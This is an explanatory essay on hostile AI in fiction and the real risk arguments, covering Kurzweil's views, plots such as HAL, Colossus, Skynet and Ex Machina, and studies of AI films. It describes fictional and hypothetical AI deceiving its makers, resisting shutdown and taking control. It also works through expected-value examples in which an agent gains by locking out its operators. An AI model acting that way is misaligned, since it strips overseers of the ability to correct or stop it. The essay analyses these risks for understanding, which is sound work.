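# Hostile AI in Fiction and Whether the Fear of It Is Justified

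## What did Kurzweil say about hostile AI in films?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that people need intelligence to do. Films and novels have long imagined its future, often depicting a machine that outthinks its makers and then sets out to destroy them. Scientists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies seriously debate whether AI could one day endanger humanity as a whole. This debate is hard to separate from the fiction because many people saw the danger on screen long before they heard an argument for it.

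The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects great good from AI, also discussed its dangers in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), an oral history recorded in Mountain View, California, on 13 July. The interviewer, Dag Spicer, asked whether people should feel hopeful or a little concerned about machines that match human intelligence. Kurzweil replied that people had always used fire and stone tools both to create and to destroy. He said that AI at the human level and beyond will be the most powerful technology people ever create, and that it will have the power to destroy them if they do not build their moral values into it. He mentioned the debate over "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, terms he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI. He conceded that facing an AI that is much more intelligent than you and "bent on your destruction"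 is "not a good situation to be in". People had to avoid getting into that situation, he said, because only a still smarter AI on their side could protect them.

In 2009, Kurzweil agreed that the situation at the centre of many plots about hostile AI would be very bad, but he doubted that events would lead there. He called the war of man against machine, as science fiction and films present it, unrealistic. He expected people to merge with their technology, first by carrying it and later by putting it into their bodies and brains, so there would be no separate camp of machines to fight. He could imagine a war between groups of humans, each with machines that multiplied its power to destroy, and he granted that this might be frightening too.

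### Why the concession carries weight

Kurzweil was the principal inventor of the first machine to read print aloud to blind people, and he later became a director of engineering at Google. He is better known for his forecasts. He holds that the power of information technology grows exponentially, while people intuitively expect it to grow in a straight line. Thirty steps of one add up to only 30, while thirty doublings exceed a billion. From this exponential growth, he predicts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029 and that around 2045 will come what he calls the Singularity, a period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.

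Kurzweil's optimism predates his forecasts. When Spicer asked about science fiction, Kurzweil named the Tom Swift Jr. novels, which he had read between the ages of eight and ten. As he remembered them, each novel put the human race in danger, and the young hero retreated to his basement and came up with a clever invention that saved it. The fiction that shaped him reversed the plot of hostile-machine films by making technology the rescuer.

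By 2009 Kurzweil also had a public role to protect. The computer scientist Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, described him as the leading public voice about AI and counted him among the experts trying to soothe fears raised by films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Hibbard thought the soothing was a mistake, and he quoted Kurzweil's claim in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". Kurzweil was treating shared values there as a consequence of humans merging with AI. He conceded much more in his answer to Spicer, where he treated them as something that people must build in and might fail to.

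Someone in Kurzweil's position has every reason to dismiss the danger outright, and he did not, which is decent evidence that the point he conceded is hard to deny. It is not evidence that the danger is likely, which Kurzweil doubted.

### What he has said since

Five months later, in h+'s *Ray Kurzweil* (2009), an interview with a magazine about enhancing humans with technology, he explained that he did not consider his vision of the future utopian because new technologies bring new problems. He ranked AI as the hardest of these. He could describe a technical defence against an engineered virus, a system that sequences the virus within a day and produces a medicine within days, but he saw "no purely technical solution" for unfriendly AI. He said that nobody could keep an AI safe by adding a small piece of code, because its safety depended on its goals and intentions. He was fairly optimistic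 that humanity would survive, but less optimistic that it would avoid painful episodes, which he compared to the Second World War.

In the same interview, Kurzweil complained that science fiction films tend to add one invention to an otherwise unchanged world, so that robots with human minds live among today's cars and coffee makers. This is a fair objection to films as forecasts of daily life, but it does not bear on whether an advanced machine might be dangerous.

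His public remarks over the next decade kept to this pattern, though his emphasis varied with the question. In 2015, in StarTalk's *Gazing into the Future with Ray Kurzweil*, he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that biotechnology already posed a risk to human existence, but that the risk from AI was "off in the future". He also found it reassuring that the world already had two or three billion AIs, counting every smartphone, whereas films show one AI against humanity or two groups of humans fighting over one AI. A year later, in StarTalk's *A Conversation with Ray Kurzweil*, he remarked that people who fear AI have watched too many dystopian films. Yet when Tyson asked for his own list of worries, his first example was AI running amok as in *The Terminator*. He was partly reporting the alarm of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so the answer does not show that he had changed his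 mind, but he did not dismiss the worry either. In 2017, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he joked that people accused him of being an optimist and, in the same answer, called the downsides of these technologies "existential", meaning that they threaten humanity's survival.

Kurzweil's reassurance relied partly on there being time to prepare. In *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, an essay for *Time* magazine, he noted that the median AI practitioner expected human-level AI only after several decades, while he expected it in 2029. Either way, he argued, there was time to devise ethical standards, a project he traced back to the Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov. He still predicted human-level AI by 2029 in a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which is transcribed in the collection *Ray Kurzweil* on the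 LifeArchitect website. He has kept his larger vision too, writing in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which The New Republic reviewed in *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, that "we will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". By his own timeline, the risk that was distant in 2015 is now about three years away, and most of the time for devising standards has passed.

How near the machines really are is a separate matter from Kurzweil's calendar. The leading systems in October 2026 are language models. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text how to continue it, and that its developers then train further to act as an assistant or agent; the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT are examples. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, as a program does when it has the task of arranging a trip and searches for flights,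 compares prices and pays. Three results from 2026 give an idea of the level:

- METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is as far as its tests can reliably measure.
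- The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that humans can solve completely. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gave the best AI score as roughly half of one per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) the foundation reported 62.7% under its standard conditions.
- OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.

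None of this is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A system that outdid the best mathematicians, lawyers and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program is too narrow, however strong it is. Kurzweil's "much more intelligent than you" describes an AI of roughly that level, and none exists yet.

### One conditional and two open questions

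Kurzweil concedes that if an AI far more intelligent than people aimed to destroy them, they would be in grave danger. This is close to trivial, because intelligence in this debate roughly means the ability to find ways of reaching one's goals, and anything very good at that would threaten people if its goal were to destroy them. The concession doesn't tell us whether such an AI will exist, just as agreeing that a large asteroid on course for the Earth would be dangerous doesn't tell us whether one is coming.

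The claim is not quite trivial, because intelligence is not the same as power. An AI might lack the means to act, or people might have a powerful ally, the one exception Kurzweil allowed. Still, few participants in the debate spend much effort denying that such an opponent would be dangerous. They disagree about whether such an AI could exist and whether it would have to be malicious to do damage.

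Four terms help explain the second of these disagreements. A hostile AI aims to harm people as an end in itself, like the film machine that hunts down survivors because it wants them dead. An indifferent AI harms people as a side effect of pursuing another goal or as a means to it. For example, a system told to maximise a factory's output might divert a town's water supply without any ill will towards the town. Unfriendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for any powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare, whether or not it is hostile. It would include both the film machine and a sufficiently powerful factory system. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A cleaning robot that learns to hide dirt from its own camera, when its owner wanted a clean floor, is misaligned, though it poses little threat to anyone.

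With these terms the whole risk can be written out. Let E stand for the existence of an AI far more intelligent than people, H for its being hostile, I for its being indifferent in the sense above, and D for disaster. Leaving aside disasters that people cause by misusing an obedient AI, the probability of disaster is

P(D) = P(E) × [ P(H given E) × P(D given H and E) + P(I given E) × P(D given I and E) ].

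Kurzweil's remark implies that one term of this formula, P(D given H and E), is high. Two people can agree on that term and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose both put it at 0.9. The first thinks such an AI is 80% likely to exist and, if it exists, 50% likely to be hostile, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, from the hostile branch alone. The second puts those probabilities at 10% and 5%, which gives 0.45%. The numbers are invented, but the eightyfold difference comes entirely from the terms on which Kurzweil conceded nothing. The formula also has a second branch, in which the AI is not hostile, and the phrase "bent on your destruction" doesn't describe that case.

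Kurzweil moved between the two branches without saying so. His sentence about building in moral values fits both, since an AI can lack human values without hating anyone. Yudkowsky's distinction, which he cited next, also fits both. But his example was the hostile case, which films had made familiar. A reader who remembers only the example will think he acknowledged a smaller danger than he did.

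Kurzweil has long been surer than most of his colleagues that such an AI could exist, though he says they have moved towards his view. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the consensus at a Stanford conference on his 1999 forecast was that human-level AI was hundreds of years away, and that a quarter of the experts thought it would never come. The consensus was 50 years at a Dartmouth conference in 2006, and between 20 and 30 years at one in Asilomar, California, in 2017. These figures are Kurzweil's own recollections, and he has a stake in the matter. They also concern human-level AI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus, Tyson's other guest in the 2015 programme, objected to what he called false precision. He said that hardware had improved exponentially but general intelligence had not, and that the voice assistant Siri understood its users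 no better than the chatbot ELIZA had in the 1960s. His comparison with ELIZA now looks wrong, but his objection to exact dates has held up better, because a smooth trend in the price of computation does not by itself determine when a machine will acquire a given ability.

Marcus also addressed malice. He said computers had become vastly better at chess without caring about people at all, and he took this as a reason to doubt that machines would set out to kill everyone. This is a reasonable argument against the hostile AI of the films, but it doesn't rule out harm from an AI that is indifferent to people. Marcus seems to have recognised this, because before the programme ended he raised the possibility that machines might turn people into paper clips. In this stock example, an AI with the goal of making paper clips uses everything within reach as raw material. Marcus thought the chance of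 this was very small, though probably not zero, and that humanity should work to bring it as close to zero as it could.

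## Why do machines in fiction turn on people?

Few famous machines in fiction want people dead for its own sake. Most kill to protect themselves or because they are following an order whose consequences nobody thought through, which makes them more like Marcus's paper-clip maker than a murderer with a grudge.

The idea that machines might displace people also began without any assumption of malice. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines", an article that applied the theory of evolution to technology. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller finds a country that has given up its machinery. Three chapters reproduce the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants. It compares the twenty million years that conscious beings have had to develop with the progress machines have made in the last thousand, and it concludes that people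 should stop the machines while they still can. The argument requires only that machines improve faster than people do. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, still found it persuasive in 1951, when he cited *Erewhon* and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

### Revolt, and Asimov's answer to it

The familiar story of machines revolting comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are workers made of artificial living matter, and a company called Rossum's Universal Robots sells them worldwide. A woman who pities them persuades one of the company's scientists to make some of them more like people, and these robots come to resent their masters. They organise, declare humanity their enemy and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare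 because he works with his hands as they do. The robots then face extinction too, because the instructions for making them have burned and they cannot reproduce. The play ends with two robots who have learned to love each other.

By the end these robots are hostile in the strict sense, because they have declared that they aim to exterminate humanity, but their grievance is a human one. Kanta Dihal, a scholar of AI narratives, connects stories of this kind with stories of slavery and argues that the uprising plot is not about the technology itself, according to a Reviews in History review of an essay collection that includes hers. Her reading fits *R.U.R.* well. If it is right, readers can learn a good deal from the play about masters and workers but very little about how a real machine would behave, because a machine would first have to be capable of minding that it is a servant.

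Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) had already supplied the basic plot, although its creature is made of flesh. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which summarises four workshops that Britain's national academy of sciences held with Cambridge researchers in 2017 and 2018, describes the complex as a staple of AI fiction ever since. Asimov had read many such stories as a young man and was tired of them. He explained in the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that he thought about robots as an engineer would. People put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, so the makers of robots would surely build in safeguards too. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics:

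1. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, allow a human being to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey the orders of human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

Asimov got his plots from the ways in which these laws could go wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot nearly kills two men without ever rebelling. The men, who are on Mercury, send it to fetch selenium they need to survive, but it doesn't return, and they find it running in circles around the selenium pool. One of them had given the order casually, so the Second Law pulls the robot only weakly towards the pool. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, which pushes it away from a danger near the selenium. The two forces balance at a certain distance, and the robot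 would circle there indefinitely. One of the men finally breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, since the First Law overrides the other two.

Asimov's more lasting contribution to robot fiction was probably not the Three Laws but the kind of story in which a machine does harm while following its rules. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025), a study of 113 films, claims that the Three Laws have governed robot fiction since Asimov introduced them, but that is hard to reconcile with the Terminator.

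### Machines that carry out their orders

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL is supposed to give accurate information to the two astronauts who are awake, but it also has to hide the mission's real purpose from them. It reports a fault in an antenna part. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part and begin to doubt HAL. They go into a sealed pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills one of them outside the ship and shuts off the life support of three colleagues in hibernation. The other astronaut, Dave Bowman, gets back on board and removes HAL's memory units one by one.

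The film leaves the cause of the breakdown partly open, while its sequel *2010* (1984) blames the conflicting orders. Either way, HAL's reasoning can be reconstructed. It has to complete the mission, and the crew has become an obstacle because they are about to disconnect it. HAL shows no hatred of the astronauts and is an indifferent AI in the sense defined earlier.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer's orders don't contradict each other. The United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles, with the task of preventing war, and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. The two governments agree, then become frightened and cut the line, and the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. When the people who built Colossus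 secretly try to regain control, it detects the attempt and kills to enforce obedience. It finally offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death. It has carried out its task, since there will be no more wars. The designers wanted peace between free countries but only gave it the task of keeping peace, which makes Colossus a clear fictional case of misalignment.

The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes its title and the Three Laws from Asimov. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, sees that people keep fighting wars and poisoning their planet despite the robots' help. It concludes that the First Law obliges it to protect humanity from itself, even if some people must die, and it uses the company's newest household robots to impose a curfew. In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy also quietly extend the First Law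 from individual people to humanity as a whole, a principle he later named the Zeroth Law. Asimov presented their guidance as mostly benign. The film turns it into a coup, so the Three Laws lead to the kind of uprising he wrote them to avoid.

Jack Williamson went further in "With Folded Hands" (1947), whose robots have a single directive: to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They interpret harm so broadly that they forbid almost every activity, and they treat anyone who is unhappy with this until he is happy. These robots fit the definition of "indifferent" because the harm they do is a means to another goal, though the word is awkward for machines so attentive to human welfare.

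A machine can also harm people because its owners want it to. In *Alien* (1979), the science officer of a cargo ship, Ash, turns out to be an android with secret orders from the company to bring back a deadly organism, even if the crew dies. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of robot and AI decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction, lists Ash's attack on his crewmate Ripley as an act of aggression. This describes the behaviour fairly but leaves out the motive. A safety engineer would want to know the motive first, because a corrupt owner calls for a quite different remedy than a violent machine does.

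### Machines that protect themselves

In *The Terminator* (1984), a machine in human form arrives from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the man who will lead the human resistance. It was sent by Skynet, a computer network built for American defence. A soldier from the future explains to Connor that Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, so it fired its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies at home.

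Skynet is a borderline case. It first kills people as a means of survival, but by 2029 it is hunting scattered survivors through the ruins, and extermination looks more like a goal in itself. The films never make clear whether it is, and the plot works either way.

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of an internet company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to his isolated house to judge whether a robot, Ava, has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb that she is attracted to him and needs his help to escape. Nathan eventually reveals that the real test was whether she could manipulate Caleb into helping her get out. Ava goes further than Nathan planned. She kills him with the help of another robot, then leaves Caleb locked in the house and takes the helicopter that came for him. She shows no sign of hating Caleb, but once she is free, he is no longer useful to her.

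In three of these plots, the machine turns violent or deceitful because people are preparing to switch it off. HAL learns that the astronauts are discussing it, Skynet's operators attempt it, and Nathan plans to wipe Ava's memory and use her body for the next model. The writers seem to have found that audiences will accept, without further explanation, that a machine wants to keep existing.

### The machine that hates

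In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the machine fits the strict definition of hostile AI. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to run a world war too complex for human generals. The computers merge into a single conscious mind, AM, which kills everyone on Earth except five people. It keeps them alive underground for more than a century and tortures them. AM can think, but it can't move about the world or enjoy it, and it blames humanity for making it that way. When four of the five escape by dying, AM turns the last survivor, Ted, into a shapeless creature that cannot harm itself.

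In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the war computer AM keeps the last five people alive to torture them, and gains nothing from it except their suffering. A machine that only wanted safety would have killed them too, and one that wanted resources would have ignored them. Ellison had to give AM a human kind of resentment to make the story work, because a war computer would otherwise have no obvious reason to want revenge.

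### From 2023 to 2026

Recent films have mostly reused these motives in new combinations. Verdict's survey of new AI films describes *T.I.M.* (2023), in which a robot manservant becomes infatuated with the woman of the house and then violent. In *Atlas* (2024), a humanlike AI leads a war on humanity. The villain of *Companion* (2025) is a man who tampers with his robot girlfriend so she will kill for him, and in *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) the murderous doll of the first film helps defeat a military robot. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) returns to the formula of *The Terminator*, with a man from the future recruiting diner customers to fight a rogue AI.

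Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies* argues that films like *Companion* and *M3GAN 2.0* show a rapid change in how cinema portrays AI. Their robots are more sympathetic than Skynet, but sympathetic robots are not new. *Forbidden Planet* had one in 1956, *Star Wars* had two in 1977, and *Terminator 2* had a reprogrammed killer defending the family its predecessor had hunted. Finding out whether the balance has shifted would require counting the sympathetic and hostile machines in films over time.

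### What surveys of the fiction find

The broadest survey of the themes is by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, both then at the University of Cambridge. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) they drew on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | What people want from AI | Matching fear | What might happen instead |
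|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Much longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity | They lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease | Freedom from work | Obsolescence | They lose their jobs and their purpose |
| Gratification | The fulfilment of their desires | Alienation | They come to prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | The power they built turns on them |

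Cave and Dihal argue that control links the hope and the fear in each pair. The hope lasts while people feel in control of the technology, and the fear takes over when they lose that control. This is especially plausible for the fourth pair, because Colossus, Skynet and AM all begin as weapons. Their owners build them to dominate an enemy, and the speed and independence from human operators that make them good weapons also make them impossible to recall. Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with their machines belongs to the first pair, and he seldom discusses the matching fear.

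The survey classifies themes by its authors' judgement and does not measure how common each theme is. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, restricts the survey's scope to Western narratives in English. In Japanese fiction, intelligent machines appear more often as friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018). Stories of machine uprisings are therefore not equally common in every culture with robots.

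Several later studies that count friendly and hostile machines contradict the common impression that AI is nearly always the villain, which the German broadcaster DW repeats in the title of *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025). Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a data blog article, used a computer model to analyze more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia and found that AI characters are villains about half the time. That proportion has hardly changed in seventy years, but the number of AI characters has grown, and they now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films. The article's joke that AI therefore has a 50% chance of seeking our annihilation doesn't follow even within fiction, because a villain may threaten only a single household.

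The film scholar Nadine Hammele makes this distinction in a smaller study of Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s, which leaves out cyborgs and alien robots. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) summarises her results. In 29 films the AI is a threat, in 21 it needs to escape from people who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it, and in 20 the story is about a relationship between an AI and a human. If no film counts twice, threats make up about 41% of the total. But the AI threatens a whole society in only 15 of the 29, so the plot that people associate with AI films accounts for roughly one in five. Hammele also found that the threat had changed. From the 1970s to the 1990s it came mostly from physical strength, as with the Terminator, while in the 2010s it came from cunning and manipulation, as with Ava, and from connections to networks.

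Peiro and colleagues ran 565 pages of plot synopses through software that groups passages by vocabulary. The largest group, with 27% of the classified text, contained words such as "gun", "shoot" and "run", and they named it "antagonist". The next, with 22%, came largely from the *Star Wars* films, and they named it "support" because the machines there fight alongside people. These percentages can't serve as a count of villains, because films with longer synopses contribute more text. The action in the two groups is similar, since both kinds of story consist mainly of fighting.

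The best-supported finding is that fear of AI in fiction has stayed steady. In The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, the film scholar Paula Murphy reports on more than 50 films. She finds that their preoccupations followed the technology of the day, from video games in the 1980s to the internet in the 1990s, while fear of AI remained "remarkably consistent". Because the fear stayed the same while the machines changed completely, it probably comes more from storytelling than from the machines. The fear could still be justified, since a story that persists for dramatic reasons can also describe a real danger.

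The most popular films may be darker than average. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, chose nine features with at least 200,000 votes each on IMDb and linked the live-action dystopias among them to pessimism about technology. Nine films are too few to establish that popular films are darker, but if they are, that would help explain why people remember AI as the villain almost every time, when the counted share is nearer to half.

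### Why drama prefers a villain

Stories need conflict. A perfect world makes a dull story, as participants in the Royal Society's workshops noted, so writers find dystopias much easier to make engaging. This explains why so much fiction about AI is gloomy. What a scriptwriter needs from an opponent explains the machines' hatred and humanoid bodies.

A story's opponent needs a face, and in film and television human actors are the cheapest way to provide one. Saffari and colleagues (2021) examined robots in the most highly rated science fiction films on IMDb and found that 74 of the 108 AI robots had a humanoid shape, a result cited in *Position* (2024), a paper critical of inflated claims about AI. When the opponent is a network, the script usually gives it a physical stand-in. Skynet barely appears in *The Terminator*, and Arnold Schwarzenegger's character does the chasing. The Entity in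 *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a program that tries to start a nuclear war, shows how hard it is to make software a compelling villain without a stand-in. Stat Significant's author complains that the characters spend scene after scene explaining its plan and that it has none of the charisma of a good human villain.

Audiences also want a motive they can recognise, and resentment, ambition and fear of death need no explanation. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and use their bodies as a source of energy while feeding them a simulated life. The machines exploit people on an enormous scale but with indifference, much as a farm exploits animals. An indifferent system makes a poor antagonist, so the film adds Agent Smith, a program who tells a prisoner that humanity is a disease and that he can't stand its smell. His disgust isn't necessary to the plot,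 but it gives the audience a motive they can recognise.

The machine must also have a weakness, or the film would end too soon. Bowman can reach HAL's memory units, and the heroes of *I, Robot* can inject VIKI with a substance that destroys its circuits. Fictionphile, a film website that sorts 61 films by how their AI plots end, calls them "warnings built around wish fulfillment", because the machine could end everything but a brave person can stop it. *Colossus* is an exception, because it ends with the computer in charge and its creator vowing never to accept its rule.

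Commercial incentives reinforce these habits. The Royal Society quotes Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, on how studios approve new films based on the success of old ones. Successful films about killer robots therefore lead to more of them, and the *Terminator* series had reached its sixth film by 2019.

Films are a heavily selected sample of the futures people can imagine. Suppose writers think up 100 futures with advanced AI. In 10 the machine is hostile, in 30 it is indifferent and does serious harm, and in 60 nothing very dramatic happens. Studios film 6 of the hostile ones because they make good thrillers, 3 of the indifferent ones and 3 of the quiet ones. Half of the 12 films now feature a hostile machine, although only a tenth of the imagined futures did. Hostile machines outnumber indifferent ones by two to one in the films, even though indifferent ones were three times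 as common in the imagined futures. This can happen without any writer misjudging anything. A viewer who treated the films as a forecast would overestimate the danger from malicious machines and underestimate the danger from indifferent ones.

The preference for a good plot also shapes how these stories end, and it makes people's chances against a hostile AI look better than they would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for people's tendency to judge a scenario more likely when it would make a good plot, and to neglect dull ones. There is little drama in engineers noticing a fault and correcting it within hours, or in an AI winning before anybody knows there is a conflict. Screenwriters therefore favor a long, evenly matched war, though a machine far more intelligent than people would have good reason to avoid one.

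## Why might an AI that does not hate people harm them?

The main argument for taking the risk from AI seriously concerns an indifferent machine, the kind that screenwriters find hard to use. It needs four premises:

1. An AI could be very intelligent and have almost any final goal, including one that takes no account of people.
2. Certain means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would help it to achieve almost any goal.
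3. A capable agent would therefore pursue those means.
4. It would pursue them far enough to cause a catastrophe for humanity.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, warns against assuming that an agent will seek power because power would be useful to it, or that it will cause a catastrophe because it seeks power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want more money or influence want to rule the world.

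### Intelligence and goals

The premise about goals is what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence again means skill at finding ways to reach one's goals. A brilliant agent could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, since planning is as useful for counting sand as for curing diseases.

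Bostrom argues that a machine's cleverness would not necessarily stop it from pursuing a pointless goal, such as counting sand, or from hurting people. He draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a machine could know everything about human morality and have no wish to act on it. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan superbly. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could organise his whole life around this preference with great skill.

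The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. It implies that a machine could be intelligent enough to be dangerous without being kind. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to give a machine, or that all goals are equally likely. The thesis is hard to reject when it is limited in this way.

### Means that help with almost any goal

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already described how such an agent might behave. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He used a chess robot as his example because it sounds harmless. In his conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that without very careful design the robot would resist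 anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people with no drive to fill out tax returns still do it, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals.

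Bostrom lists five such means, and a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi can illustrate them all. It has a reason to keep running, because it will calculate no more digits once it stops. This reason is weaker for software than for people, since a program would lose little in a hardware failure if an exact copy could continue its work. The machine also has a reason to protect its goal. If a programmer changed the goal to calculating square roots, the machine would calculate fewer digits of pi, which is bad by its current goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, applies the same reasoning to the chess robot, which would resist being changed to play checkers as well. Bostrom allows exceptions here too. For example, an agent might adopt the new goal of keeping its promises so that others would be willing to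 make deals with it.

Greater intelligence would help with nearly any goal because it leads to better decisions. Omohundro stressed that a machine that improves its own program benefits for the rest of its future. But intelligence also takes time and storage. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology would help the pi machine get more computation from the same materials and energy, as long as the gain exceeded the resources used to develop it.

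The machine also has a reason to acquire resources, because with more matter and energy it could build more computers and calculate more digits. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a reason to acquire more resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could use more resources to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do and checking sacrifices nothing it cares about, it will keep checking. The example only works for an agent that tries to raise its chance of success however small the gain; an agent that stopped once it was 99% sure would be harmless.

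A machine whose goal is to calculate pi could harm people without disliking them. They might switch it off or change its goal, and their farmland, power stations and bodies consist of matter and energy that it could use. Survival and resources are useful to agents whose goals extend into the future, and we can be about as sure of this as we are that money is useful to people.

### When does it pay to resist shutdown?

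*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a chess-playing AI has a reason to protect itself because it can't play chess once somebody has turned it off.

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and cares about nothing else except the effort its actions take. There is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. It can prevent this, perhaps by locking them out of its account, but the effort subtracts 1 from the value of the result. Complying gives it a 70% chance of finishing, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Locking them out guarantees that it finishes, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that chooses the option with the higher value will lock its operators out.

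An agent benefits from resisting whenever the probability of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than what it loses by resisting. Here 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 1. The agent would comply if the chance of shutdown were below 10%, or if it would lose more than 3 by resisting. Good behaviour from such an agent is therefore weak evidence about its goals, because it may comply only while it would lose too much by resisting. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that cooperates with people because cooperation currently produces more digits of pi, and that would stop as soon as it expected more digits from destroying people.

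An obvious remedy is a penalty for interfering with the operators. With a penalty of 5, preventing the shutdown is worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the agent complies. But the penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If the task is worth 100, complying is worth 70 and resisting is worth 94 even after the penalty. With the same risk of shutdown, the agent will resist whenever the task is worth more than 20. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for misalignment in which an achievable amount of some goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity, and he asks why anyone should expect developers to build and deploy agents like that. A rule against interference that applies regardless of the stakes would avoid the problem, but an agent with such a rule would no longer choose simply by the highest total.

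### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different remedy. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats the human's decisions as evidence. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

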